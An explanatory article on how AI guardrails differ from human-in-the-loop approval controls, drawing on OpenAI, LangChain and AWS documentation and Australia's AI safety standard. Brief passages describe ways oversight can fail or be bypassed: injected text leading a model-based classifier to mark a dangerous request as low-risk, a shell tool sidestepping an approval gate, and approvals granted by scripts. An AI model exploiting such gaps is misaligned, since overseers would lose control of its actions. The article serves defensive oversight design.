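# Guardrails and human-in-the-loop controls in AI systems: where one ends and the other begins

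## What "guardrail" and "human in the loop" mean, and why the boundary is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as email, files or payment services. Two terms dominate discussion of the limits that organisations set on what their agents can do. A *guardrail* is, roughly, a measure that keeps an AI system within acceptable bounds. A *human in the loop* is a person who takes part in the system's operation, for instance by approving its actions. Developers, lawmakers and researchers disagree on whether a human in the loop is one kind of guardrail or a different kind of control, partly because each term has more than one meaning.

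Suppose that an online shop's customer-service agent is about to send a customer a refund of 180 euros. It does this through a tool call, a single request to use a tool, in this case the shop's payment service. Four things could stop the money:

- A spending filter: a small program reads the amount in every tool call and blocks anything above 100 euros.
- An approval gate: the request waits on an employee's screen, and no money moves until she clicks "approve".
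- A supervisor who watches refunds on a dashboard and can halt the agent. If he looks away, the refund goes out.
- An account without refund permission: the payment service rejects the agent's request, whatever the amount.

The customer cannot tell these apart, because in each case no refund arrives. A shop can also combine them, using a program that lets small refunds through and sends larger ones to the employee. The rule that selects which actions go to the gate is called a trigger rule, and passing the decision up to the employee is called escalation. Stopping a large refund then requires the program to forward the request and the employee to refuse it, so it is not obvious where the automatic check ends and the human one begins.

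### Two senses of "guardrail"

In the broad sense, a guardrail is any technical or organisational measure meant to keep an AI system within acceptable limits. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a governance scheme for clinical research and other regulated fields, defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries that constrain AI behavior". All four obstacles to the refund fit that definition, and so would a rule in the staff handbook.

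In the narrow sense, a guardrail is an automatic check that runs while the system operates and can allow, block, change or refer an input, an output or an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record and verify what agents do, states, "Runtime guardrails check agent behavior before, during, or after execution." Early runtime guardrails mostly screened text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a model that sorts a chatbot's inputs and outputs into safe and unsafe. Agents need more than text screening. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for checking tool calls, gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer, where Llama Guard's verdict depends on the surrounding text even though what matters is that the deletion cannot be undone.

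*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents fail, describes a detailed design for the newer kind. Software intercepts each tool call before it runs and examines the agent's plan, the proposed call and the data the call would send. It then allows the call, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback so the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the software permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

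Of the four obstacles to the refund, the spending filter is clearly a guardrail in this narrow sense, and the employee and the supervisor are not. The missing permission is harder to classify. It blocks the refund automatically, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* includes authorisation among the things a guardrail can check, but the payment service does not examine the details of this refund.

Writers switch between the two senses of "guardrail" without saying so. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidelines for AI agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The ministry describes the country's whole approach to AI as guardrails combined with space for innovation, using the word for public policy. In the same announcement, an executive of the firm Resaro lists "agentic guardrails" as an example of a mitigation that organisations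 can implement, apparently meaning something a firm can install.

### What the road metaphor suggests

Merriam-Webster's *Guardrail* entry dates the word "guardrail" to 1860. Its figurative use also predates the current interest in AI. Hennessey (2023), in *No Guardrails*, recalls a March 1993 *Wall Street Journal* editorial with the same headline that lamented the decline of social norms in the United States. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger (2024), in *Guardrails*, a book about human decisions, apply the term to norms, laws and technology.

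The US Federal Highway Administration's *Guardrail Basics* (2015) describes a barrier that shields a motorist who has already left the roadway. The barrier is passive, always in place, and works the same way whoever hits it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) adds that a road guardrail, once in place, protects people "without any further human involvement". The paper argues that this is the wrong model for AI regulation and proposes a leash instead, which protects passers-by only while somebody holds the handle firmly. Coglianese and Crum are writing about law, where they prefer duties on firms to manage their own risks over fixed rules, so their argument does not transfer directly to a shop's refund software. But in their analogy the employee at the approval gate resembles the person holding the leash, so it seems odd to call her a guardrail.

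Others take the metaphor less strictly. Bryson (2024), in *Guardrails*, a blog post written alongside her review of Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger's book, stresses their point that guardrails are not walls, because people can climb over or move them. Human agency is the core of the book. Bryson had expected it to be at least partly about the guardrails that companies were putting on chatbots in 2023. She describes those guardrails as rules that make false or objectionable output less likely but cannot guarantee success.

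Like AI guardrails, steel guardrails don't guarantee safety, because how well they work depends on a vehicle's size, speed and angle. Staff at the digital agency dxw debated whether to stop using the word, and dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) sets out the case against it, which is that a physical rail is fairly predictable and that when it fails, people can usually see the damage and where it gave way. A client who expects the same of an AI guardrail may feel safer than they should.

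### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

In its strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person must contribute before the system's output or action can take effect. An employee who must approve each refund before an AI agent issues it is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the agent on a dashboard and can stop or change what it does is *on* the loop, because the agent issues refunds by default unless he intervenes.

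"Human in the loop" commonly has a wider meaning. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) include people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. They attribute this range to three fields whose uses of the term have merged. In aviation, the human in the loop must prevent an automated system from causing unintended harm, as a pilot does with an autopilot. In work on autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential action. In machine learning, the human supplies judgements that developers use to train the model further.

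An employee who approves refunds may do all three jobs with one click. She is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, she releases the money, and her click may later serve as training data. But the jobs are easily separated. Someone who labels last month's refunds as correct or incorrect is a human in the loop in the machine-learning sense but cannot stop today's refund. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that agents now ask their own users for approval, so the person who wants the task done is also the overseer who should doubt it.

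*Human oversight* is the broader activity in which people who are prepared and able to reduce a system's risks monitor it and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns and trains particular people for it. The paper measures effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Its examples of intervention include correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision and retraining the system.

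A person can be in or on the loop and provide none of this. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car struck and killed a woman. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was. The human "driver", whose task was to monitor the system and take over if it failed, was distracted, allegedly by a television programme on her phone.

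### The other controls

Approval gates and filters work alongside several further kinds of control.

*Training* shapes a model before anyone uses it, for example by rewarding the responses that people prefer. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that training gives only statistical assurance, because it makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. The paper finds a similar weakness in written instructions, which don't guarantee that the model will follow them.

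A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, and *permissions* limit what its accounts and tools can do. *AgentTrust* treats sandboxes as necessary but separate from checks on actions, because a sandbox constrains where an action runs but does not evaluate the action itself.

*Monitoring* follows the agent's behaviour while it runs, and *audit* examines the records afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* classes both as runtime guardrails, though audit fits the narrow sense of the term poorly because it cannot stop a refund that has already been issued. *Shutdown* stops the agent altogether, and either a person or a program can trigger it.

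### Three answers, and what depends on them

One view is that a human check is a type of guardrail. Kandikatla and Radeljić take this view, listing human-in-the-loop oversight as a runtime control alongside anomaly detection, which is software that flags unusual behaviour. The argument for it is that the two serve the same function. A filter that blocks the 180-euro refund and an employee who declines it both keep the money in the shop's account, and the system's designer has to decide where to put each of them.

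Another answer treats guardrails and human-in-the-loop controls as separate types within a larger set of controls. Singapore's guidelines roughly follow this approach, with separate headings for limits on an agent's powers, checkpoints at which a person must approve, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update of 20 May 2026 added practices and case studies on topics including automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable so far. This gives some support to treating the two as separate, because automation bias affects people but not spending filters. An employee can also notice that a customer's story makes no sense, which no rule about amounts would catch. Still, Singapore's ministry was using the headings to sort advice,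 not arguing for a definition.

On the remaining view, the categories overlap, so some human checks are guardrails and others are not. Gaube and colleagues' account of oversight fits this view, though they don't use these terms. They distinguish between a person who corrects or halts single outputs in real time, a developer who watches for declining performance over many tasks and eventually retrains the system, and a compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties. The real-time overseer looks much like a guardrail, but the developer who later retrains the system does not.

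Whether a human check counts as a guardrail has practical consequences. Suppose the shop tells its customers that its agent "has guardrails". McGill University's *Guardrails can help ensure safe, fair and transparent AI* (2025) quotes a lecturer who defines guardrails as "the systems, norms and checks" that ensure safe, fair and transparent use. Under that definition, the spending filter alone could make the shop's statement true, and customers wouldn't learn whether any person can stop a wrong refund. Or suppose the shop replaces the employee at the gate with a second program. If she counted as a guardrail, the shop has as many guardrails as before, but if a human check is a separate kind of control, the shop has lost its only one. Where a law requires human oversight, as Gaube and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, this distinction determines whether the shop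 complies.

### Four questions to ask of any check

Since the labels are unreliable, it helps to ask of any check who or what decides, what happens if nobody acts, where the check is enforced, and who is accountable for the decision. For the refund, the answers are as follows.

| Control | Who or what decides | If nobody acts | Where the check is enforced | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
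| Spending filter | Software, by a limit that somebody set earlier | Refunds up to 100 euros go out; larger ones stop | Between the agent and the payment service | Whoever set the limit, or the shop |
| Approval gate | The employee | The refund waits | In the software that holds the tool call | The employee, or the shop that gave her the task |
| Supervisor with a stop button | The agent, unless the supervisor steps in | The refund goes out | At the dashboard, if the stop command works in time | Open to argument |
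| No refund permission | The administrator who set up the account | The refund fails | Inside the payment service | The administrator, or the shop |

A check can exist in name only, so it matters where it is enforced. If the shop merely writes "ask before sending refunds" into the agent's instructions, the approval gate is only a request to the model, and the payment service will carry out any tool call that arrives without an approval. An approval step built into the payment service would block unapproved refunds whatever the model did.

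The responsibility column is the least settled. The employee's name is on the approval, but she may have had only four seconds and a one-line summary to help her decide. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight structures that "give humans the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". With a filter, nobody makes a decision when the money moves, so any blame has to fall on the person who set the 100-euro limit, perhaps a year earlier and with different customers in mind.

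## One approval step in two developer toolkits

Developers can get an approval gate, which holds a tool call until a decision arrives, from a toolkit, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain, a framework that works with models from many companies, both include one. OpenAI classes this gate as "human review", separate from guardrails, while LangChain classes it as a guardrail. To compare them, suppose a customer types "Cancel order 123" to a shop's support agent, which has a tool named `cancel_order`.

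### The request in OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, guardrails automatically validate input, output or tool behaviour. Human review pauses the run (one execution of the agent, from request to final answer) so that someone can approve or reject a sensitive action. OpenAI recommends guardrails for blocking forbidden requests, redacting answers and checking a tool's arguments, and approvals for cancellations.

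The customer's message goes through the guardrails first. An input guardrail is a function that reads the message and returns a result containing a true-or-false value, the *tripwire*. If the value is true, the SDK raises an error and stops the run. In OpenAI's example, a second agent checks whether the customer is asking the support agent for help with maths homework. "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?" triggers the tripwire, but "Cancel order 123" would not.

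By default, this check runs at the same time as the main model. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for JavaScript developers, warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time the tripwire fires. Without an approval gate, the order could be gone by then. Developers who want the check to finish first have to change a setting.

The JavaScript guide also shows, by accident, how literally an automatic check works. The condition in its homework example is reversed, so the tripwire fires when the message is *not* about homework. A shop that copied the code would block questions about orders and allow questions about algebra homework, a mistake that an employee told to refuse homework questions would be unlikely to make.

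The approval gate comes into play once the model has decided to act. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the corresponding guide for Python, describes the steps:

1. The model produces a tool call, `cancel_order` with the number 123.
2. The SDK checks whether the tool needs approval. The developer can require it always, or supply a function that looks at each call's arguments. That function is the trigger rule.
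3. The SDK looks for a stored decision. If a reviewer has already chosen "always approve" for this tool, the call goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the tool doesn't run. The run pauses and returns an *interruption*, which gives the names of the agent and the tool and the arguments of the call. It also returns a *state*, a record from which the run can continue.
5. The shop's application marks the interruption as approved or rejected and restarts the run from the saved state. After an approval, the tool cancels the order. After a rejection, the model receives a message to that effect and carries on without the cancellation.

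The application can store the state in a database and resume from it days later, even if the server has shut down in between. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the state, because the shop may change the agent's code while the request is waiting.

Guardrails and approvals also cover different parts of the system. Suppose the shop has a reception agent that passes customers to an order agent. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, so one attached to the order agent wouldn't run on this request. Output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. Tool guardrails run whenever an agent uses the tool, but only if the developer wrote the tool as a function. They don't cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer.

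Approvals cover more actions than guardrails do. According to the JavaScript version of OpenAI's human-in-the-loop guide, an approval request from any agent in the run, however deeply nested, appears in the same list of interruptions. The shell and file-editing tools also support approvals. A developer who replaces an approval with a guardrail may therefore change which actions the check covers as well as who makes the decision.

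### The same request in LangChain

LangChain's approval gate is *middleware*, code that runs between the steps of an agent's work. LangChain's examples involve emails and databases, but the gate can hold any tool call, including a cancellation. The developer adds `cancel_order` to a list of tools that need review. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes how the middleware compares each tool call with that list and, if it finds a match, halts the agent and saves its state. The agent resumes when a decision arrives.

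| Step | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the tool | A setting on the tool, `needs_approval` | An entry in the middleware, `interrupt_on` |
| Hold only some calls | A function given to `needs_approval` | A function named `when` |
| Stop before the tool runs | Interruption | Interrupt |
| Save the work | A state that the application stores | A state stored under the conversation's ID |
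| Decide | Approve or reject | Approve, edit, reject or respond |
| Continue | Restart the run from the state | Call the agent again with the same ID |

The two toolkits work in nearly the same way and differ mainly in the decisions a reviewer can make. If the customer meant order 132, a LangChain reviewer can correct the number and let the call run, whereas an OpenAI reviewer would reject the call with an explanation. LangChain's "respond" option is meant for tools that collect a person's answer to a question, and it passes the reviewer's words to the model as the result of a successful call. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. If an employee used it to write "No, that parcel has left", the model might then treat the order as cancelled.

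LangChain's trigger rule can also override the reviewer's decision. The rule runs once when the model proposes the call and again when the agent resumes. If it returns "no review needed" the second time, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop wants approval only outside office hours and writes a rule that checks the time. The customer asks at 8:55, and an employee rejects the cancellation at 9:05. The shop is now open, so the rule no longer calls for review, and the agent cancels the order anyway. LangChain tells developers that the rule must give the same result for the same call, but the employee has no way of knowing that this one doesn't.

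### Does a person fit LangChain's own scheme?

LangChain's *Guardrails* describes guardrails as "validating and filtering content at key points in your agent's execution". It divides them into deterministic guardrails, which use rules such as keyword lists and text patterns, and model-based guardrails, which use a language model or a classifier to judge meaning. It also lists human-in-the-loop middleware as a built-in guardrail and calls it "one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions", although an employee who approves cancellations is neither a rule nor a model.

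This is not strictly a contradiction, because LangChain writes that guardrails "can be implemented" in these two ways, which doesn't exclude others. The scheme also fits the part that LangChain supplies, which is the middleware and not the employee, because comparing a tool's name with a list is as deterministic as filtering by keyword.

If the guardrail is only the middleware, though, it is hard to see why it should be especially effective for high-stakes decisions. The middleware would hold order 123 whether the employee read the request or approved everything unread. The value of the step depends on her judgement, which fits neither approach. LangChain also gives no measurements to support the word "effective".

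So the wording is loose rather than inconsistent, because it uses one name for both the trigger and the decision that follows. The trigger is a guardrail in the narrow sense, since it automatically refers an action to someone else, but the decision is not automatic, at least when a person makes it.

### "A person or policy"

Guardrails and human review also overlap in OpenAI's toolkit, although it appears to separate them more clearly. OpenAI writes that human review pauses the run so that "a person or policy" can approve or reject the action. But OpenAI defines a guardrail as an automatic check on tool behaviour, and a policy that approves tool calls fits that definition.

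The sample code shows that the approval step can run without a person. In OpenAI's version of "Cancel order 123", the program prints "Approval required: cancel_order", and the next line approves it. In LangChain's guardrails example, an agent is told to email a team, pauses for approval, and immediately resumes with the decision "approve" written into the code. Another example, in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* for JavaScript, uses a rule that rejects the database command and approves everything else.

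Documentation samples are short by design, and developers are presumably meant to replace the line of code that grants approval with a screen where an employee decides. OpenAI's Python guide does include a program that stops for a person to type yes or no before it looks up the temperature in Oakland.

Still, the samples run as they are, because neither toolkit can tell where an approval came from. When a LangChain reviewer edits a call, the JavaScript middleware by default tells the model that "a human reviewer replaced this tool call before it ran". The model would receive the same note if a script had made the edit. OpenAI also supports automatic approval deliberately. For some tools, developers can supply a function that approves or rejects at once, and the run continues without pausing. (OpenAI's coding agent Codex goes further and has a model review requests, a feature that applications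 built with the SDK don't inherit.)

In practice, OpenAI's two categories therefore differ in whether the run waits. A guardrail returns its result while the run is in progress, whereas a review can pause the run for a week. The pause allows a person to make the decision but doesn't guarantee that one will. OpenAI's Agent Builder, a visual tool that the company scheduled for shutdown on 30 November 2026, fits this reading. OpenAI's *Node reference* lists human approval among the tool's "logic nodes", with if/else branches and loops, and guardrails among its "tool nodes", with file search.

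### What happens if nobody answers

In both toolkits, an unanswered request stays pending and order 123 stays uncancelled. Approval gates are usually meant to hold an action until someone approves it. But delaying a cancellation can have the same effect as rejecting it, because the parcel may leave the warehouse before anyone looks at the request.

Neither toolkit's basic example sets a time limit, so the developer has to decide what happens if nobody responds. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes an expense-claim example in which the program sends a reminder after 4 hours, escalates to a manager after 24, and stops waiting after 7 days. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", meaning that the action doesn't go ahead if the review times out.

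Although a missing reviewer stops the cancellation by default, a broken guardrail can let it through. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, a check that cannot run, for instance because someone mistyped a model's name, reports by default that nothing is wrong, and the agent continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode and offers a stricter "fail-secure" mode that raises an error instead.

### Where the check sits, and whose name is on it

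Both toolkits enforce approval inside the agent's own software, just before the tool runs. The shop's order system doesn't check for approval. If the agent also has a shell tool that can reach the order database, it could cancel order 123 without calling `cancel_order` or triggering the approval step. OpenAI therefore recommends independent limits on files, networks and accounts alongside approvals, though it gives this advice specifically for cybersecurity work.

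In the OpenAI and LangChain samples, an approval includes the decision but not the name of the person who made it. A shop that wants to know later who approved cancelling the order has to record that itself. Cloudflare's example keeps a log with a field for the approver's identity, but the example's approve button always fills that field with "admin", so the log would not identify who approved the expense.

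### OpenAI's earlier guide

OpenAI has not always separated guardrails from human intervention. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* covers human intervention in its chapter on guardrails, and its conclusion lists "human-in-the-loop intervention", along with input filtering, as a form of guardrail. The guide is undated, but it recommends o1 and o3-mini as advanced models, which places it around early 2025. It classifies human intervention as LangChain does, and applies that classification to the same Agents SDK for which OpenAI now separates the two.

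The guide leaves the same point unresolved as LangChain's page. It lists seven types of guardrail, including safety classifiers, filters for personal data and output validation, but none of them is a person. The closest is "tool safeguards", which rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high and can use that rating to escalate to a human.

The guide gives two reasons to involve a person. One is repeated failure, such as when the agent still doesn't understand the customer after several attempts. The other is a high-risk action, such as cancelling an order, but the guide recommends human oversight of these actions only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The shop can then remove the employee's approval step. OpenAI doesn't suggest removing the safety classifier on the same grounds.

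### Three tiers at AWS

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, starts from the action instead of the type of control. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers:

- *Autonomous*: low-risk, reversible actions, which the agent simply carries out.
- *Notify*: medium-risk actions, which go ahead while an operator is made aware of them.
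- *Approve*: high-risk or irreversible actions, which need a person's explicit approval.

Cancelling order 123 could fall into any of these categories. If the customer can easily order the item again, cancelling does little harm. If it was the last one in stock, the cancellation may be impossible to undo. The shop has to decide in advance which category applies and write that down as a rule. AWS recommends enforcing the rule at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

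AWS uses "guardrails" here to mean Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an automatic filter. It removes actions that violate policy before reviewers see them, so that people spend their time on ambiguous cases. AWS keeps automatic and human checks separate, as OpenAI now does, but also specifies that the automatic check comes first.

The notify tier is the hardest to classify. The employee receives a message that the agent is cancelling order 123, and the cancellation goes ahead whether or not she reads it. She is not in the loop, because the action doesn't need her approval. She is on the loop only if she can still stop or reverse it, which a notification doesn't let her do. A shop could call this tier human oversight even if nobody could prevent a wrong cancellation.

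AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a companion page on security, uses a different set of tiers: autonomous, single-reviewer and multi-reviewer. It also warns that if a language model decides which actions need approval, and reads the same untrusted text as the agent, an attacker can write text that causes the model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to ultimately determine which requests reach a person.

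The companion page also covers standing permissions, where a reviewer approves a kind of action once and the agent stops asking. AWS notes that the reviewer then exercises judgement when granting the permission, not when the agent acts. It advises against grants that cover every future operation of a given type. OpenAI's "always approve" option comes close to such a grant. If an employee chooses it when approving the cancellation of order 123, the agent can cancel any other order during the same run without asking again.

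### Mistakes that the names invite

OpenAI's term "human review" can mislead readers, because a script can give the approval. A manager who reads in a design document that cancellations go through human review has no reason to suspect this. Separating guardrails from human review may also lead developers to choose one control per risk and skip automatic validation when a person is checking. The employee reviewing a cancellation would then see `cancel_order` and the number 123, but couldn't tell from these whether the order belongs to this customer. A tool guardrail could check that. OpenAI presents the two controls as working together, so a developer who made this mistake would be misreading its advice.

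LangChain calls several different controls "guardrails", which makes them look interchangeable. One of its examples combines four: a keyword filter on the request, redaction of email addresses, human approval for sending email, and a model that judges whether the agent's final response is safe. Once the agent has decided to send an email, only the human approval can stop it, because the safety model runs after the email has been sent. If the shop built the same stack around `cancel_order` and later dropped the approval to save time, it would still have three guardrails, but none could stop a cancellation the agent had decided on. The safety model would pass the final response, "Order 123 has been cancelled", because nothing in that text is unsafe.

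Treating a person as one more layer also hides what she needs to do the job. She gets tired, unlike a keyword filter, which works at any hour and checks every request the same way. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers who connect agents to outside tools to keep approvals on for "every operation, including reads and writes". But AWS warns that sending everything to reviewers causes fatigue and rubber-stamping, so developers have to design the system with a way to decide which requests are worth a person's time.

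Some toolkits avoid the dispute by using a broader term. Strands Agents' *Interventions* uses "interventions" to cover authorisation, guardrails and steering, and each intervention returns a decision such as "proceed", "deny" or "confirm". Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes human approval as an intervention that returns "confirm" and then waits for an answer. The developer can supply any function to collect it, so here too the answer may not come from a person.

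## Australia's ten guardrails, with human control as the fifth

A guardrail in Australian government policy is something an organisation does, rather than something a programmer installs, as in a developer toolkit. On 5 September 2024 the government published ten guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024). The standard creates no new legal duties. It covers every organisation in Australia that builds or uses AI, though its first version concentrates on deployers, meaning those that use an AI system to provide a product or service.

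In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails*, the online version of the list, guardrails are "ongoing activities for organisations". An organisation that follows all ten will:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for AI, a strategy and training
2. identify and reduce risks, and repeat the assessment over time
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
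4. test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards
5. provide for "human control or intervention" in its AI systems, so that people can oversee them in a meaningful way
6. tell people when AI makes decisions, talks to them or generates content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its results
8. share information with its suppliers and customers about data, models and systems
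9. keep records that let outsiders check whether it complies
10. consult the people its systems affect, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

Most of these guardrails are management duties. None is itself an automatic check on a system's actions, though a firm might install such a check to meet the second or fourth. Human control is the fifth guardrail on the list, so a human check clearly counts as a guardrail here.

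### What guardrail 5 requires

Guardrail 5 is titled as a human-control measure, but its eight items are mostly about staffing. Under it, the organisation makes a competent person accountable for each AI system and gives that person the tools, resources and authority to intervene. Before the system goes live, the organisation documents what oversight, intervention and monitoring it needs. It also assigns teams to run and maintain the system, puts someone in charge of overseeing third-party AI, and trains both users and operators. If it buys the system, its contract with the supplier sets out which of them oversees what.

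None of the eight items mentions an approval gate or a stop button. The online shop with the refund agent could make its head of customer service accountable, train her, and write down when she should step in, and the agent could still send 180 euros without asking anyone. The standard leaves the choice of "necessary tools" to the shop, though one could sensibly read the phrase as requiring a way to halt the agent.

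*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and contrasts it with oversight, which means monitoring what others do without acting directly. By these definitions, guardrail 5 has control in its title, but its items mainly cover preparations for oversight. The department's labels support this reading. It links each part of the standard to Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and it links guardrail 5 only to accountability, whereas it links testing to both accountability and "reliability and safety".

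Guardrail 5 is therefore clearest on the last of the four questions to ask of any check, who is accountable for the decision. Every system has a named accountable person, and the organisation's leaders also remain accountable because the standard doesn't let them delegate or outsource that responsibility. It doesn't specify what happens if nobody acts or where the check is enforced. By contrast, the OpenAI and LangChain toolkits fix the exact point at which a tool call stops but don't record who approved it.

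The standard has one true approval gate, which comes under guardrail 4, on testing. Nobody may deploy a system until the person accountable for it has given approval. That person is in the loop in the strict sense, but approves the system once rather than approving each of its actions. For individual decisions, the only guidance under guardrail 4 is that high-impact ones "may warrant direct human oversight".

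### A warehouse alarm, before and after launch

*Applying and adopting the standard through examples*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents four fictional cases. None cites guardrail 5 or guardrail 7 (on challenges), but all four include people with authority over a system. The ManufaxCo case best shows how that authority depends on testing.

The manufacturer ManufaxCo has built a system called SafeZone. Cameras monitor the factory floor for spills, obstructions and people entering unsafe zones, and the system warns staff in real time. It also responds to spoken commands and alerts from workers.

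The accountable owner first requires SafeZone to detect more than 90% of hazards, with fewer than 30% of its work stoppages being unnecessary. The company then runs a small pilot "under full human oversight", which produces too many false alarms. The developers trace the problem to differences between the training data and the pilot plant, such as lighting, camera angles and wall colours, and retest with new data. Meanwhile, workers report that the voice recognition works poorly, particularly for staff from multicultural backgrounds, so the owners switch to another vendor's model. They approve SafeZone for deployment only after these steps.

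Guardrails 4 and 5 depend on each other here. Without the tests, the owners would know little about the system they were approving, and nobody would have to act on the test report if the owners had no authority.

Once SafeZone is running, it stays on unless an owner intervenes, whereas before launch it stayed off until an owner approved it. The warehouses later bring in new machinery and materials, SafeZone fails to recognise the new hazards, and several near misses follow. The owners learn of these through feedback channels and order the developers to retrain the system. They have moved from being in the loop to being on it, and their intervention comes too late to prevent the near misses.

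Guardrail 7 would let people challenge a result and get a response, which feedback channels don't guarantee. Suppose SafeZone records that a worker entered an unsafe zone when she didn't, and her manager disciplines her. She could challenge the record, and ManufaxCo would have to put someone in charge of such complaints. Her challenge is worth little unless it reaches a person who can correct the record and have the system changed, which is the kind of authority guardrail 5 provides for. The test results would help that person judge whether her case was a one-off. Guardrail 7 offers a remedy but doesn't prevent the error, since a challenge can only start after the system has made its mistake.

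### The mandatory version, and its fate

In the same month, the government proposed making a nearly identical list compulsory for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose AI models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) keeps the first nine guardrails, with the fifth worded as in the voluntary standard. It replaces the tenth, consulting stakeholders, with conformity assessments, which certify that an organisation complies. The paper drew on the EU's AI Act, among other laws, and offered three ways to make the guardrails compulsory: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law, or passing a new AI Act for the whole economy. An earlier consultation had found broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough.

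*Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) summarised one of the proposed duties as a requirement to "keep humans in the loop". Guardrail 5 instead refers to "control or intervention", which seems to allow for a supervisor who can step in, while "in the loop", taken strictly, means that nothing happens until a person agrees. The difference could matter to a business. If the list had become law, a regulator or a court would probably have had to decide how much control was enough.

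The proposal for mandatory guardrails did not become law. On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws to manage AI's risks, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". Accounts differ on whether the government abandoned the guardrails or paused them. Johnson's *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) describes them as "dumped" in its first line, despite its headline. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended new regulation only as a last resort, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

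In the debate over the plan, the AI researcher Toby Walsh used "guardrails" in another sense. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, report his warning that Australia's "lack of guardrails" puts young people at risk. Walsh said this after the government scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, and he appears to have meant public regulation. A country could lack guardrails in this sense even if a company there adopted all ten of the plan's guardrails.

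### Six practices instead of ten guardrails

The government had updated the voluntary standard on 21 October 2025, six weeks before the plan. *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), from the National AI Centre within the same department, condenses the ten guardrails into six "essential practices": decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Channels for challenging a decision now come under the second practice.

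The new text is more specific about human control than guardrail 5 was. The introductory version, *Foundations*, tells organisations to build in points where people can "pause, override, roll back or shut down" a system. It also ties the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy and the stakes, and suggests mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. For low-stakes uses it suggests automated monitoring, which is odd to include under "meaningful human oversight". Presumably a person reads the alerts, but the guidance doesn't say so.

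The longer version, *Implementation practices*, ends with the National AI Centre's table of where each item of the 2024 standard went. All eight items of guardrail 5 went to the practices on accountability and on testing and monitoring, and none went to "Maintain human control". The only older items that did came from the guardrails on accountability and record-keeping. Some item numbers in the table are wrong, so it may not be reliable in every detail, but it supports the reading that guardrail 5 was mainly about who is responsible. The instruction to developers to build mechanisms for human control "during the operation of the AI system" matches no older item in the table and appears to be new.

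The headings no longer use the word "guardrail", but the longer version still does, with a different meaning. One passage mentions guardrails that make a system refuse certain tasks. Another, under "Maintain human control", lists "dynamic guardrails" among the mechanisms that enable human oversight, along with pausing the system and restricting its access to tools. In 2024 human control was one of the guardrails, whereas the 2025 text treats guardrails as one means of human control and uses the word in a sense close to the narrow one developers use.

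### A guaranteed place on the list

A practical advantage of the broad usage is that an organisation can't make up for a missing overseer with a better filter, because adopting the 2024 standard completely means adopting all ten guardrails. A developer who removes the approval step from a LangChain agent can still say that the agent has guardrails, but if a company drops guardrail 5, anyone who knows the list can ask about the missing one.

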